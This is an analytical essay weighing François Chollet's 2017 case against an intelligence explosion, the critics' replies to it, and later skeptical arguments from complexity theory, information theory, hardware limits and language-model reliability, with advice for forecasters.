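François Chollet's 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", is a good subject for these questions because he is an expert in deep learning, several well-informed critics answered him, and readers can now compare his claims with nine years of events. He also restated much of his case in a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

Chollet starts from the idea that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain comes with expectations about having hands, a mouth and eyes that move with the head, and he doubts that a newborn's brain would survive long in an octopus's body. He points out that children who grow up in the wild can't acquire language when they return to human company. He concludes that improving only an agent's brain can't make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt can't raise a factory's output. In support,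 he cites the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result about problem-solving methods.

He also thinks that most of our ability comes from civilization. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have grown up without writing, probably speaking one language of fewer than 5,000 words. The same person today would have books, computers and colleagues. Even so, people with exceptionally high IQs don't have proportionally exceptional achievements. In the interview, Chollet said that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk.

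No single person has designed an intelligence greater than their own, and Chollet expects that no single AI system will either. Civilization may eventually build a superhuman AI through the work of a great many people, and he thinks that AI will then contribute to the same collective effort.

In his last argument, Chollet treats science as a self-improving system that we can already observe. Science produces technology, and technology gives scientists better computers and instruments. Chollet says this has led to steady progress and no explosion, although science uses exponentially more resources. He cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. If progress were exponential, the total significance per decade should have risen steeply, but Chollet says it stayed flat in physics, biology and medicine.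 He argues that the easy discoveries come first, so each generation has to work harder, and that whenever one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

In the interview, Chollet called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and agreed that people can accelerate any problem-solving process. His remark that no AI will build a superior AI on its own is relevant to claim 2, and his other arguments to claims 3 and 4.

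### The octopus and the coin

Yudkowsky's point-by-point reply, which MIRI published, shows that Chollet half passes the ideological Turing test, because he describes his opponents' conclusion, but not their reasoning, in terms that Yudkowsky accepts. Yudkowsky says the scenario Chollet rejects, which begins with a "seed AI", is more or less what he meant when he coined that term in 1998. But Chollet also attributes to his opponents the idea of a "brain in a jar" whose intelligence has nothing to do with its surroundings, and Yudkowsky knows of no major technical writer on the subject who believes that.

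The no free lunch theorem doesn't help him. It says that no method beats random guessing on average over every possible problem. Three flips of a coin can come out in eight ways. If all eight are equally likely, then after two heads the next flip is still as likely to be tails as heads, and no method of prediction can do better than chance. Suppose instead that the coin has a fixed bias, and that every bias was equally likely beforehand. Laplace's rule of succession then gives the probability of another head after M heads and N tails:

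P(heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After two heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 3/4 chance that the next flip is heads. The rule adapts equally well to a bias towards tails, so it works for a whole range of coins. Yudkowsky uses it to show that some methods are more general than others in any world where the past resembles the future. A person is more general still, because she can also notice a sequence that alternates between heads and tails, which Laplace's rule would treat as a fair coin. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over worlds without patterns, but our world has patterns.

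The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies*, calls the theorem trivial and says that citing it to support a limit on AI is "not a promising sign". This is the clearest case of a missed point in the essay, and a forecaster can say so whatever she thinks about an intelligence explosion. By 2019 Chollet was more careful. He still said all intelligence is specialised, but allowed that intelligent systems have some degree of generality, which is close to Yudkowsky's view.

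Chollet's point about experience holds up better. Yudkowsky agrees that any learner needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but objects that "some" might be very little. He asks why it would matter if an AI needed three days to learn to control an octopus's body. His evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned in three days to play the board game Go far better than any human, by playing only against itself, whereas people had built up their knowledge of the game over centuries.

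A computer can play millions of games of Go and score each one immediately, while an AI researcher may have to train a large model for weeks to learn whether an idea works. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can gain experience quickly when it can simulate the whole task, but not how much of AI research can be simulated this way. Yudkowsky asks why anyone should suppose that Go differs sharply from the problems people solve, but a skeptic could equally ask him to justify assuming that it doesn't.

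When his interviewer raised the example of Go, Chollet said that explosive improvement at one specific kind of task was "probably possible to some extent". So he hadn't missed the example, but he thought it didn't generalise. His concession is still important, because AI research might be such a task, or contain several. A forecaster who could ask Chollet one question should ask whether he thinks AI research is such a task.

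The blogger aqsalose reports in *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that acquaintances who knew the subject were unconvinced by Chollet's essay, mainly because they thought he exaggerated how far intelligence is merely "situational skill". They disagree with Chollet about degree, and none of the examples on either side measures it.

### What the smartest people show

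Chollet infers from the modest achievements of very clever people that a very clever machine would achieve little more. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to chimpanzees. The smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, so by Chollet's logic no human could walk on the Moon. Humans have, so the inference must contain a mistake.

Yudkowsky also explains where he thinks Chollet goes wrong. All human brains have nearly the same design and size, so the differences between people tell us little about what a different design could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's, nor did it run 10,000 times as fast. This is a fair criticism of Chollet's reasoning because someone could accept all of it and still doubt the intelligence explosion.

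Aaronson also disputes the premise, and answers Chollet's remark about high-IQ people by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. This is less convincing, because Chollet claimed that ability needs the right circumstances, and we can't tell from three famous successes how many equally able people never had those circumstances.

Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, grants that intelligence alone rarely explains why someone changed the course of history. He mentions William James Sidis, a standard example of high intelligence that came to little. But he adds that a simulated population of average people, larger than ours and thinking faster, would make discoveries faster than we do. This answers Chollet on his own terms, because if ability belongs to civilizations, the right comparison for an AI laboratory is a large community of researchers. A company can run thousands of copies of one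 model, and the copies can use the same books, computers and internet that people use. So Chollet's argument, though strong against a single brilliant machine with no resources, is much weaker against thousands of copies that have them.

Yudkowsky makes a related point with a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves through an online forum with guidance from four strong players. Yudkowsky concludes that people combine their thinking inefficiently, because speech is so slow, and that one better mind can do the work of a great many. A single game is weak evidence for this. Scientists divide problems among specialists, which voters choosing a chess move can't do, and no one person could have built a modern computer chip.

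Chollet is right that nobody has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and this should make a forecaster more cautious about claim 2. It shows that the task is too hard for one human in one lifetime, but it is poor evidence about systems that don't die, can copy themselves and may number in the millions. Chollet gives no separate reason why those systems should have the same limit as humans.

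### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet overstates his case about growth. He writes that no complex real-world system multiplies by a constant factor in each period, and Yudkowsky replies that anyone can refute this by looking at a graph of world economic output. Chollet's claim is false, since an economy that grows by 3% a year multiplies by 1.03 each year. But such an economy takes about 23 years to double, which is not an explosion, so the error does little to weaken Chollet's conclusion.

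The critics disagree about whether scientific progress has been accelerating. Barak says it has, because scientists use their results to make further progress. For instance, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent progress has been linear. He blames bureaucracy, which he thinks would not affect a single unified AI, and says the full explanation would take a much longer discussion.

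Chollet has better evidence here than Barak or Yudkowsky, though it isn't strong. He says that people who call scientific progress exponential usually count papers and patents, which measure how many people are working rather than how much they discover. Barak proposes a mechanism but gives no measurements, and Yudkowsky explains the slow pace but doesn't show that his explanation is right. The expert ratings are at least an attempt to measure discovery, although significance has no natural unit, and a panel may judge each discovery by the standards of its time.

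Even if Chollet is right that past progress was linear, linear progress can be very fast. Suppose each discovery in some field takes twice as much work as the one before, and the amount of research doubles every 20 years. The field will make one discovery every 20 years, which is linear progress from exponentially growing resources, as Chollet describes. If AI made the amount of research double every year instead, the field would make one discovery a year. Progress would still be linear, but 20 times as fast. Whether it would accelerate further depends on how much each discovery increases the amount of research, and we can't infer that from Chollet's history, because past discoveries did not produce new researchers.

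Chollet also writes that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but had ordinary computers, they would make progress perhaps 50 times as fast, since they would still have to wait for their experiments. Taken literally, Chollet's claim implies that they would make progress no faster, which is very hard to believe. Yudkowsky's figure is only a guess, but because it is a number, someone with data on how researchers spend their time could try to improve on it.

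Here Chollet names a "bottleneck" without saying how much it slows progress, which leaves readers nothing to track. Other skeptics have since been more specific. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback between AI and AI research would have to be five to ten times as strong as it now is to sustain itself. If its strength doubled every year, it would reach that level in two to three and a half years, and if it stayed flat, it never would. Readers can dispute Naam's estimate and track whether the gap closes.

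Aaronson's verdict is fair. He finds "some valuable critiques" in the essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, a term for which computer scientists have a demanding standard. The part about science and bottlenecks gives a forecaster reason to lower her probability for claims 3 and 4, but it doesn't justify the word "impossibility" in the title. Aaronson thinks Chollet's certainty is as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty of the opposite view.

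### What Chollet has said since

Chollet's essay gave no dates or quantities, so events could hardly contradict it. No intelligence explosion had happened by December 2026, but both Chollet and most proponents would have expected that. If someone in 2017 believed that an explosion would come eventually, and gave it a 5% chance of coming by then, its absence lowers her odds of an eventual explosion by only 5%.

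His expectation of roughly linear progress has been less accurate. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been shortly before. One doubling is far from an explosion, and the faster pace might not last, but a forecaster who relied on the essay would not have expected it.

Chollet has a much clearer record on large language models. He designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that test whether a system can infer an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In June 2024 he helped launch a million-dollar prize for solving it. That month, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Francois Chollet*, he explained why he thought language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. He said he would change his view if models could adapt on the spot to tasks that were truly new to them.

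The evidence came six months later, in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the puzzles in a version that used 172 times as much computing power as its standard one. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. Chollet's reaction was recorded by the programmer Simon Willison (2024). Chollet called the result a surprising and important jump, said that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that no earlier GPT model had shown, and told people to update all their intuitions about what AI could do. He had named the evidence in advance and accepted it publicly when it came, which few people on either side of this debate have done.

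The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports on a 2025 talk in which he argued that researchers could no longer reach intelligence simply by making models bigger. He saw the field moving towards systems that work out their own solutions to new problems, much as a programmer does. He now runs a laboratory that is trying to replace deep learning with a method that searches for the shortest program that can explain the data.

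Chollet discussed that work in March 2026 on the Lightcone podcast, in *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). According to a machine-written summary, Summify's *François Chollet*, he predicted AGI by about 2030, suggested that its core might take fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and gave his own approach only a 10 to 15% chance of success. He also reportedly aims to build systems that keep improving without human involvement. That wording may not be his, but if it is roughly right, Chollet, who called an intelligence explosion impossible in 2017, now expects human-level AI within about four years and is trying to build recursive self-improvement himself.

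This is consistent with what Chollet said in 2019, when he accepted self-improvement but denied that it usually leads to an explosion. In these later remarks, he neither repeats nor withdraws his 2017 argument. A forecaster should therefore not count him among those who think powerful AI is far away, and if she quotes him as saying "impossible", she should say that the quote is from 2017. Everything he said about changing his mind concerned language models, and he named no comparable evidence about bottlenecks in these interviews.

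ARC now has a third version, and according to the summary, Chollet expects AGI at about the time of the sixth or seventh. He has therefore predicted that machines will pass several more tests before they reach AGI, and he could turn out to be wrong. Accusing him of inventing a harder test whenever a machine passes the last one would be fair if he had said each time that the current test was the final one.

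### The same questions for I. J. Good

Good's 1965 argument does no better than Chollet's essay on several of these questions. In the sentence Salvaggio quotes, Good ignores the possibility of shrinking gains and gives no rate. His word "unquestionably" also suggests that nothing could change his mind.

A forecaster can test a proponent's argument by asking whether it would also have predicted something that failed to happen. A compiler translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Because a compiler is itself a program, engineers can use an improved one to translate its own code. Suppose the resulting compiler runs 20% faster. If they repeat the step, they get exactly the same program again, because the faster compiler makes the same translation in less time, so the self-improvement stops after one round.

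Good could reasonably reply that a compiler applies a fixed set of tricks, while an ultraintelligent machine would think of new ones. But then his conclusion depends on whether the machine gets better at finding new ideas faster than they run out. Chollet considered this question but was too certain of the answer, while Good's sentence leaves it out. If "missing a key point" means leaving out a consideration that could reverse the conclusion, Good is the clearer example.

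Good wrote before anyone had published a detailed reply to his argument. People who repeat it today don't have that excuse, but some of them answer the questions he left open. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, introduced a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. These forecasts are bold, but he has stated the event, the date and the probability, so everyone will know fairly soon how accurate they were.

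### How the diagnosis goes wrong

Refuting a weak skeptic can easily make a forecaster feel that they have dealt with all skeptics. Chollet, a skeptic himself, noticed the same temptation in dealing with his critics. When his essay drew only foolish arguments and insults, he asked on Twitter whether this confirmed that he was right or only showed what sort of people argue online. Yudkowsky wrote his long reply partly because he thought Chollet deserved better opposition.

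A forecaster who has worked through Yudkowsky's reply may likewise conclude that skeptics don't understand the subject. She should then consider Erdil, who in Patel's summary gives about 20% to the same event before 2029. Erdil's odds are 1 to 4 and Kokotajlo's are better than even, a difference of somewhat more than a factor of four, which both men say is not huge. The arguments about octopuses and the no free lunch theorem don't apply to Erdil. He clearly knows that AI is improving. Although his median date for full automation is 2040, he expects AI in 2027 to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

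Explaining a view by its holder's motives is another common mistake. The writer C. S. Lewis called this "Bulverism" in 1941 and described it as assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. A proponent can say that professors deny an intelligence explosion because it threatens their status, and a skeptic can say that company staff believe in one because they own shares. Both claims may be true, but neither helps a forecaster find out how fast AI will improve. Motives matter when the forecaster has to take someone's word for something, such as confidential data from a company about to sell shares to the public, but not when the forecaster can check the argument.

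It is also easy to find a motive for almost any view. Chollet runs a laboratory that competes with large language models, which could explain why he says that scaling has run its course. But a founder who hopes to build self-improving AI might also gain from predicting an explosion, and Chollet wrote the 2017 essay while he worked at Google, years before he had a laboratory to promote.

Sometimes the person who thinks an expert has missed a key point has missed one himself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a comment on his essay predicting superintelligence by 2030. The commenter, Jim, asked whether Patel had a real job where he used AI all day, because Jim did and saw no sign of superintelligence coming. Patel replied that he used AI every day and had spent a year and a half as one of the main people arguing that AI models lack basic abilities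 to learn, which makes them less productive. He already accepted much of what Jim had observed and still expected superintelligence. Jim could have learned this by asking Patel about the models' present weaknesses. A forecaster who suspects that an expert has missed something should also ask the expert, or at least search the expert's other writing, because a short essay for general readers leaves out much of what its author knows.

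Finally, a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails. Yudkowsky says at the start of his reply that he is judging only Chollet's arguments, and that an explosion might be impossible even if they are all bad. Suppose a forecaster gives claim 3 a credence of 30% after hearing several arguments against it, including the no free lunch theorem, to which she gave a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If she then finds that the theorem is irrelevant, she should divide her odds by 0.8, which raises her credence to 35%. If she is so pleased at catching the error that she goes to 70%, she has also thrown out the evidence about science and bottlenecks. Similarly, a reader who notices that a proponent's "unquestionably" was too strong should not conclude from this that there will be no explosion.

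## Do the arguments that it cannot happen succeed?

An intelligence explosion could still be impossible even though Chollet's essay fails to prove it. Other skeptics have argued that it is impossible because of complexity theory, information theory, physics or the weaknesses of language models, and some have found real limits. But a limit affects a forecast only if AI would reach it before the event being forecast. For example, trains can't travel faster than light, but knowing this in 1825 would not have helped anyone predict whether they would become faster than horses.

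A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a limit exists and where it lies. Depending on the answer, she might change nothing, or she might change her probability for one of the four claims, the date she expects, or her estimate of the *ceiling* (the level at which systems would stop improving).

### Problems too hard for any computer

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the steps that Good had left out. One step takes AI from human level to somewhat above it. Chalmers thought people would probably reach human-level AI by an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't adjust the method to produce a more intelligent species. Programming looks more likely to be extendible because, as LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human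 intelligence* points out, all known software seems improvable.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott argued against this step in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012). In a report from the same year, *Theorem (informal statement)*, he claimed that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P equals NP.

P and NP are classes of problems. A computer can solve any problem in P in time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, for example with its square or cube. For a problem in NP, it can *check* a proposed solution that quickly. Imagine a panel of 60 switches and a long list of rules such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 40 is on". Anyone can check whether a given setting obeys every rule. The obvious way to find such a setting is to try all 2^60 of them, which would take a computer 36 years at a billion a second. With 70 switches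 it would take about 37,000 years. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody knows one that is fast for every list of rules. Most computer scientists believe that there is none, and so that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it.

McDermott took an extendible method to be one that produces a series of programs, each of which quickly solves all switch puzzles up to a certain size, with the size rising at every step. Anyone with such a method could solve a puzzle of any size by running the method for enough steps and using the resulting program. The switch puzzle is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every other problem in NP, and P would equal NP.

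Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who defend the possibility of an intelligence explosion, agreed that P probably differs from NP. They replied that McDermott had demanded too much, because an explosion requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, and people can't solve every large switch puzzle either. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott accepted this reply.

Chess is another example. On boards of unlimited size, finding the best move is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s without needing to play perfectly on every board. Similarly, a system that designs AI only needs to find a better design than people would, not the best possible one.

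McDermott also doubted that any method could be extended without limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answers that his argument only needs a method that extends slightly past human level, because the more intelligent systems it produces would then find new methods. He adds that even if human thinking were close to the best possible, AI could go much further by running faster and in greater numbers. He imagines a being that does in one second what took hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project five years.

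Five years is about 158 million seconds, so Chalmers's example requires an enormous speed-up. He gives no reason to expect one soon, and he was arguing about what would happen within centuries. But the example shows that a limit on clever methods need not limit what AI can achieve.

McDermott's theorem should not change a forecaster's probability or date for any of the four claims. It does slightly lower the limit on what a machine could achieve, because if P differs from NP, even a machine far beyond human ability will be unable to solve some puzzles in a reasonable time. Gwern discusses a looser version of the argument, in which many interesting problems become exponentially harder as they grow, so extra intelligence might achieve little. Whether P differs from NP can't by itself settle how much extra intelligence would achieve.

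The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from *computability*, the study of what a computer could work out given unlimited time. An ordinary computer can't create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so he concluded that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that if human brains are equivalent to ordinary computers, then mice and Einstein belong to the same class, and the theory doesn't show that Einstein is near the top of that class.

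Another claimed proof concerns a method closer to the ones engineers use to build AI. Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued in 2024 that learning from examples of human behaviour could not produce human-like AI, because the computation would take too long. They claimed to show that a method that could do this could also solve a problem that computer scientists have good reason to think intractable.

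Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, shows that the proof, if sound, would also mean that no computer could learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, or even to tell dark pictures from light ones. Computers learned to recognise ImageNet pictures more than a decade ago.

The proof's mistake is to assume that the examples could be any data that a computer can generate efficiently, including data that someone has scrambled with a code. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no learner can learn from some data of this kind. Human behaviour is much more orderly. A record of chess games, for instance, follows the rules of chess. Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that machines can't learn human-like intelligence, and doesn't claim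 to have proved that they can. A forecaster who lowered her probabilities because of the proof should reverse that change.

### Learning from a changing world

Another argument starts from the claim that the world is too changeable for mathematics to capture. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is impossible because human minds and their surroundings are not *ergodic*. In an ergodic process, averages over one long history equal averages across many parallel histories.

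They illustrate the difference with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average over all players rises by 5% a round, so after 100 rounds it is about 130 times the starting sum. But a typical player wins half the rounds and loses half, and a win and a loss together leave 90% of the money. After 100 rounds, the typical player has about 0.5% of the starting sum. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge how a typical player would do.

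The usual mathematical guarantee that a model will perform well on new data assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never meets this condition, and that no amount of training can therefore produce a model that copes with it.

The argument fails because "no success" does not follow from "no guarantee." People also learn from the past and act in a changing world without any guarantee, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains are physical systems that respond well to new situations. They think nobody could obtain a mathematical model of a whole brain, but engineers train AI without writing down equations for a brain, so a proof of impossibility would have to cover every other physical system that might do the same job. Landgrebe and Smith also object that even a perfect simulation of a brain would reproduce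 only one possible history, but a human researcher also has only one history and can still do research.

Their thesis also goes well beyond the four claims, since claim 2 requires AI to match people only at AI research. They predict that machines tested on continually renewed material will fail on anything absent from their training. But they acknowledge that models already achieve measurable, though lower, scores on tests designed to prevent memorisation. o3's result on Chollet's ARC puzzles also counts against the prediction.

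Landgrebe and Smith make a better case when they criticise benchmarks. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its strong models had not solved consistently in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that some leading models could reproduce reference solutions from memory. When a newer test with private code was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified, though the new problems were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such failures don't prove their thesis. The failures are a reason to give less weight to public benchmark scores when judging claims 1 and 2, but they don't change the ceiling.

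### Training on one's own output

The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, seems to show that an AI can't produce a better successor by training it on the AI's own writing. If someone has only a blurred photograph of a car, no processing can recover more information about the number plate than the photograph contains. In the same way, a model can't learn new facts about the world just by rereading its own output.

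Experiments have shown that language models can degrade when trained on text from earlier models, a problem researchers call *model collapse*. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text from the previous one. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the problem mainly to the gradual loss of information about the real data.

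Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain the loss with a simple calculation. They measure a model's diversity as the probability that two of its outputs, drawn at random, will differ. If the next model copies the frequencies in a sample of N outputs, the expected diversity is

(1 − 1/N) × the previous diversity.

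About 63% of the diversity disappears in 100 generations with samples of 100, but only about 0.01% does with samples of a million. Even with an unlimited sample, imitation alone can at best reproduce the original model, so it gives no direction for improvement.

This result rules out one naive idea of recursive self-improvement, in which a model writes endless text and each successor learns to imitate it. But few proponents have that process in mind, and two changes to it avoid the problem.

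One way to avoid collapse is to keep the original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing them. The proportion of real data can even shrink towards zero, provided it does not shrink too fast. In the simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, if real data supply half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, only 1% of the initial error remains after 99 updates. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half of the initial error never disappears.

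The other change is to check the model's output against something outside the model. A Go program can generate all of its own games because the rules determine who won. Proof-checking software can reject a false proof even if the model rated it as correct, and timing a rewritten program shows whether it runs faster. If an AI proposes a thousand changes to its training code and keeps those that work best on data it has not seen, it is learning from the tests as well as from itself. Users also add outside information when they report that an answer was wrong.

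Computation can also make existing information usable. Suppose a coin is hidden in one of 1,024 boxes. Specifying the right box takes ten bits of information, and the boxes contain all ten from the start. By the formula Zenil and colleagues derive, opening half of the boxes makes an average of 5.5 bits available to the searcher. AlphaGo Zero likewise reached superhuman play from a short set of rules, without any new facts about Go.

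Zenil and colleagues say their thesis is narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. They also tested 26 language models on number sequences generated by small programs. After 24 symbols, the best model trailed a simple statistical rule related to Laplace's by 4.5 bits, meaning it had given the sequence about 1/23 of the probability the rule did. This is evidence that language models are not ideal predictors, but human scientists aren't either, and they still make progress. The title's claim that a singularity is not near applies to systems that don't build and test explicit models, such as programs or equations. Zenil and colleagues write that developers have already begun adding such methods, and they mention the systems Fable and Astra.

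A harder difficulty is that a system that keeps improving at science in general would also have to improve its tests, whereas in Go the test of success never changes. It would have to decide which experiments to run, and notice when a high score no longer meant a better system. If it trained its own judge, the two might agree more and more while both became less accurate. A recent review, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, says that models revising their own text usually stop improving within a few rounds, and that flawed reflection can reinforce a mistake.

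Information theory therefore brings a forecaster's probability for claim 3 close to zero for a system that has no contact with anything outside itself. The theorem has little effect on the estimate for the systems companies are building, but the weakness of self-assessment is a reason to doubt claims 2 and 3 somewhat more. That doubt should be greatest where answers are hard to check, as in choosing which research problem matters, and least where they are easy to check, as in making code run faster.

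### The limits of hardware

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that let large models run on cheaper machines, argues that the physical limits of computing rule out general AI and superintelligence. Computation uses energy and happens in a physical place, so a chip has to move data as well as calculate, and moving data takes more resources over longer distances. Designers have made chips much better at AI by using less precise numbers and specialised circuits, but they can make each change only once. Dettmers thinks the most useful changes are nearly used up, and that steady gains in AI performance need exponentially growing resources. He expected only one or two more years of scaling.

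Physics does set an absolute limit on the energy efficiency of chips like today's. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Today's AI chips use very roughly 10^-12 joules for one arithmetic operation. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the chips would be using about 300,000 times the minimum. Engineers may never get close to that minimum, but the limit still allows chips to become far more efficient.

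The human brain shows that physics allows human-level intelligence. It runs on about 20 watts, which is enough to do AI research. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. Nobody knows how to build a machine as efficient as a brain, but anyone who argues that physics caps intelligence at or below human level has to explain why brains are an exception.

Dettmers's strongest points are about engineering and cost, so they mainly affect timing. If chips stop getting cheaper for the same performance, progress will depend more on spending and better algorithms, and claims 2 to 4 will probably take longer. A forecaster might also lower her probability for claim 4, since an explosion has to happen within a few years and factories take time to build. But improvement could still continue, because a better algorithm can do more with the same chip. A forecast of one or two years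 of scaling will be easy to check by the end of 2027.

Luuk derives a limit on speed instead of power. In his model, a researcher repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. He measures intelligence as the probability that the researcher picks the most productive hypothesis available instead of choosing at random. Each test takes the same time however intelligent the researcher is. If a person's probability is 0.1 and a superintelligence's is 0.9, the superintelligence can make progress at most nine times as fast. In his simulations, a researcher who always picked the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to make every available gain when tests were quick, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

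The ninefold limit follows from the mathematics, but the 0.1 is an assumption. If human researchers pick the best hypothesis only once in a thousand times, the limit becomes 900, more than enough for an explosion. Luuk also says the restriction is weaker in purely digital work, where tests can be fast, and much of AI research is digital. His result is a good reason to doubt takeoffs that require new physical technology within days, but by itself it is little evidence about whether a takeoff could happen over three years.

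### Language models and reliability

Yann LeCun's objection applies only to language models, so a forecaster who accepts it still has to estimate how soon another technology could replace them.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) reads LeCun's 2022 paper as arguing that human-level language requires a *world model*, an internal representation of how things behave, and that language models lack one. A large enough neural network could in principle represent such a model, so Guerzhoy thinks the question is whether a network can *learn* it from text alone. He finds that a surprising number of skeptical arguments reduce to claims about what a network can learn, even when they sound like claims about what is possible at all. Only empirical evidence can settle such claims, so forecasters should raise or lower their probability as new results come in.

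LeCun also makes an argument about errors, which is easier to test. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. If each token has a 0.1% chance of introducing an error the model can't recover from, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right only 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never is. Models should therefore nearly always fail at long tasks. Yet by May 2026, METR was reporting that Anthropic's Mythos succeeded in half of its attempts at software tasks that take a person about 16 hours. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument wrongly assumes that models can't correct their errors. A model that runs its program and sees an error message can go back and fix the code.

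Results like this should lower a forecaster's confidence that language models are a dead end, although they don't show that these models can do everything a researcher does. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's chart covers only software tasks and counts a success rate of 50% as enough. That rate would be too low for a working programmer. Marcus also suspects that much of the improvement comes from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks rather than larger models.

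How much the 50% matters depends on whether someone can recognise a success. If an AI makes five independent attempts at a task, each with a 50% chance of success, at least one will succeed 97% of the time, so 50% is very useful when a quick test can pick out the good attempt. But if a project has ten steps in a row and nobody checks any of them, a system that succeeds at each step half the time will finish about one project in a thousand. With 95% reliability at each step, it would finish 60%.

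Marcus's objection is therefore much stronger against claim 2, which removes people from the work, than against claim 1, where people can discard the failures. A forecaster who thinks reliability is improving should treat the objection as a reason to expect claim 2 later, not to rule it out. Suppose the risk of failure is the same in every hour of a task. A system that succeeds half the time at 16-hour tasks would then succeed 99% of the time only at tasks of about 14 minutes. If the task length it could handle at each success rate doubled every six months, it would take about three years to reach 99% reliability at 16 hours. The delay could be longer if the last errors are the hardest to remove.

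If Marcus is right about the tools, that counts against people who said larger language models would be enough, but not against recursive self-improvement, because claim 2 concerns AI systems, including whatever tools they use. He also suspects that the new methods work best in subjects such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. This is more relevant, and the same weakness appears when a model has to judge its own work.

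Marcus compares extending METR's chart indefinitely to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in a few months to weigh a trillion pounds by the time it goes to college. He is right that the doubling must stop, but the comparison doesn't show at what level. We know roughly when babies stop growing because we have seen adults, and nobody has seen the AI equivalent of an adult.

He also made a testable forecast. His "strong intuition" was that Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the tasks in the Remote Labor Index, a test of how much paid online work AI can do. A low score would support his view that success in software doesn't carry over to most jobs. It would be weaker evidence about AI research, since much of that work is software.

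### Sixty years without a case

Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and none has happened since. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that this absence, after decades of effort and hundreds of billions of dollars, calls for a Bayesian update towards skepticism about near-term catastrophe. He adds that no system had shown sustained self-improvement without human involvement, and that human researchers had thought of every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

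The absence of an event is evidence against a claim if the claim made that event likely by now. But Good's argument begins with a machine that can outdo human designers, and no such machine existed during this period, so sixty years without an intelligence explosion are poor evidence that one cannot happen.

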